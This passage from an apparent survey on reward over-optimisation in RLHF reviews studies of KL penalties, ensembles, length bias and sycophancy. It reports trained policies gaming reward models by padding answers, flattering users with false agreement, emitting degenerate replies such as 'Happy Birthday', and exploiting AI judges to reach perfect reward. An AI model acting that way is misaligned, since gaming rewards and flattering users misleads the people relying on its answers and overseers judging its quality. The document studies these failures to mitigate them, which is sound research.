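Over-optimisation also appears without a gold model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is very consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

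Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true scores with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true score ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

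They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the peak gain from best-of-n closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Log M alone fitted almost as well (0.990), while M itself fitted badly (0.571). The returns from more data therefore diminish quickly, though the exact formula is less certain. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so we don't yet know whether the rule holds when training changes the policy.

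A more accurate reward model isn't always safer to optimise. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used two kinds of AI judge to train policies to write stories. Judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories were more accurate on a fixed test than those that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge produced better policies at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

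Larger judges still helped, and a policy with 4 billion parameters benefited from a judge with 14 billion. However, the gold model was an immediate judge and may have rated policies trained with immediate judges too highly. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the immediate judges' policies 42 times, which is close to chance. Policies with high gold ratings could also have obvious faults. In one case, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating was at its peak.

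### KL penalties and early stopping

If responses get worse as they move away from familiar text, the simplest remedies are a KL penalty and early stopping, which means ending training before quality falls.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without it. The researchers warn that other training settings might change this result. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) is more favorable, describing the penalty as a significant help against reward hacking but also as limiting what the policy can learn.

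That limit can hold the policy back long before over-optimisation becomes a problem. Raychev and colleagues tried several values of β, which restrains the policy in online DPO much as a KL penalty does. With the strongest restraint, 0.1, the policy's gold rating peaked at 357 on the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses. With the weakest, 0.002, it peaked at 1,122.

Early stopping requires a measure of quality that training does not optimise, such as fresh human judgements. That measure has to be checked repeatedly because the right time to stop varies. With the same reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, and two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Early stopping limits the damage, but it does not correct the reward model's errors, so it does not allow further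 improvement.

### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

An ensemble is several reward models trained on the same task, for example from different random starting points. If five of them give a strange response scores of 9, 8, 2, 7 and 8, a cautious trainer can use the lowest score, or subtract an amount that grows with the disagreement. This guards against errors that differ between models, but it can't remove a bias that all of them learned from the same raters. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one, Eisenstein and others write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

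Fresh comparisons address a different problem, which is that the policy now writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Raters compare the current policy's responses, the reward model is trained on their choices, and the policy's training continues. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds should add b × d × log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that the constants stay the same in every round. More rounds also can't correct the raters' biases.

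Baldo and colleagues use a method called Dynalize to look for flaws during training without collecting new human judgements. At intervals, a language model reads some of the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model appears to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. With Dynalize, training could continue for longer and led to better results on outside benchmarks. Without it, the habits spread to most responses and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. Dynalize still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits it had found, so retraining alone had not solved the problem.

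### Longer responses

Raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, since an answer that explains more usually needs more words. Length and usefulness are therefore correlated in the comparisons. The reward model is trained only to predict which response won, and word count may predict this almost as well as content does. The policy can then raise its score by adding either information or padding, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

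Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, separated the two by grouping responses into bands of 20 tokens. They compared the scores within each band before and after PPO, because a gain among responses of the same length can't come from length. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. An AI judge compared both kinds of policy with the model before reinforcement learning:

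| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions rated by people) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogues, synthetic preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain in score came from longer answers. On Stack, less of the gain came from length, perhaps because the answers were already close to the maximum length.

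The policies rewarded only for length did about as well as the normal ones. This can't be fully explained by the judge liking long answers, though it may have. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight ordinary answers won only 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

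One correction is to balance the comparisons so that the longer response wins no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently, it had mostly learned to prefer longer responses. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation on WebGPT, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy.

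Corrections during reinforcement learning also had drawbacks. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the shorter answers won only 45% of comparisons with answers from normal PPO. Subtracting a length penalty kept the score from rising on two of the three datasets.

Newer corrections have had mixed success. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method tested lowered the correlation only from 0.533 to 0.468. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a much larger effect from rescaling rewards according to length. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average response length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, the average stayed almost unchanged at 1,178, and the model's score on a chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

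Penalizing length can make responses shorter but introduce new faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from a response's score for every 100 tokens. The model's responses became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both problems.

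Lamparth and colleagues explain that when a correction reduces the reward for one flaw, training can exploit another flaw correlated with it. They prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a real fix from such a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the policies' responses.

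### Agreeing with the user

Paid raters can also teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user is right, a truthful response agrees with them, so raters who reward truth also reward agreement. A reward model trained on their ratings may then learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses.

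The reward model behind Claude 2 had learned some of this bias. It preferred persuasive responses that agreed with common misconceptions over bare corrections 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose agreement over these 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable on harder misconceptions, so more comparisons from non-experts might not solve the problem.

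A 2026 study by Meta researchers suggests that raters' taste for agreement is weaker and less general than this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

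| Dataset | All claims | False or unjustified moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In many comparisons, the two responses were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, but Chatbot Arena is a clear exception. Its voters judge answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values. The raters and their instructions therefore seem to matter a great deal. AI judges can introduce the same bias. Instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with instructions that played them down.

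*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that a weak bias can still have a large effect after strong optimisation. Suppose a reference model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time. Corrections always score 1. Nine out of ten agreeing responses score 0, but the tenth is charming and scores 5, so agreeing responses average only 0.5. With a strong KL penalty (β = 10), the best policy agrees 19.4% of the time, slightly less than the reference model. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it agrees 59% of the time, because it produces the charming responses far more often.

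For each of a set of questions containing a user's mistake, the researchers also scored 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This may help explain why Sharma, Tong and Korbak's team found in 2023 that best-of-n with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds.

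Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing:

penalty = β × log(average of e^(score/β) for agreeing responses / the same average for corrections),

or zero if this is negative. In the example with β at 1, the penalty is 1.76 points, which brings agreement back to exactly 20%. They didn't test this formula in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so it needs a reliable way to detect false claims and agreement with them. A policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

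### Several separate scores

A length or agreement penalty is one example of a broader remedy, which is to score different qualities separately. If helpfulness, accuracy, length and agreement each have their own score, a developer can see when the total rose because of padding or flattery. The developer can also set limits, such as ignoring a gain in popularity when accuracy falls.

Using several scores makes faults easier to see but doesn't prevent them. Training still has to combine the scores, and a gain in one can outweigh a loss in another, as it did when Meta gave more weight to hearts. Each additional score is also another imperfect measure that the policy can exploit.

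### Do token-level rewards make over-optimisation worse?

Dividing a response's score into token rewards that add up to the same total doesn't change which policy is best, so the best policy still exploits the same errors in the score. Training might still reach those errors faster with token rewards. *S2T-RLHF* argues that dividing the score finely amplifies its noise, though its experiments gave only partial support. A direct test would train the same policy with the score divided and undivided, then compare the quality of responses at equal scores as training continues. The experiments with ABC, RED and SCAR did not make this comparison.

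In SCAR's results on summaries, the score rose much more than the judge's preference did, which may be a sign that the score was pushed too hard. But training on the undivided score might have shown the same gap if it had continued until it reached the score SCAR reached.

The evidence of harm is clearer when a separate model judges each step, because the step scores then add new targets instead of dividing an existing one. *Stop Summation* (2025), which introduced the PURE method for mathematics, describes a way of setting the baseline that penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to write each solution as a single step. In another run, the policy answered problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Adding a check of the final answer helped, but training still collapsed when the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards.

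Models can also exploit a reward for critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that was rewarded both for choosing the right response and for writing critiques like those of human raters. Late in training, it kept repeating identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct choices fell.

Policies can exploit a single score for the whole response as well as more detailed rewards. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested AI judges that scored mathematical solutions step by step and as a whole. When step scores counted towards the reward, the policy learned to add unnecessary steps. It also exploited the judges when only the verdict on the whole solution counted, reaching a perfect reward with two of them within 100 training steps.
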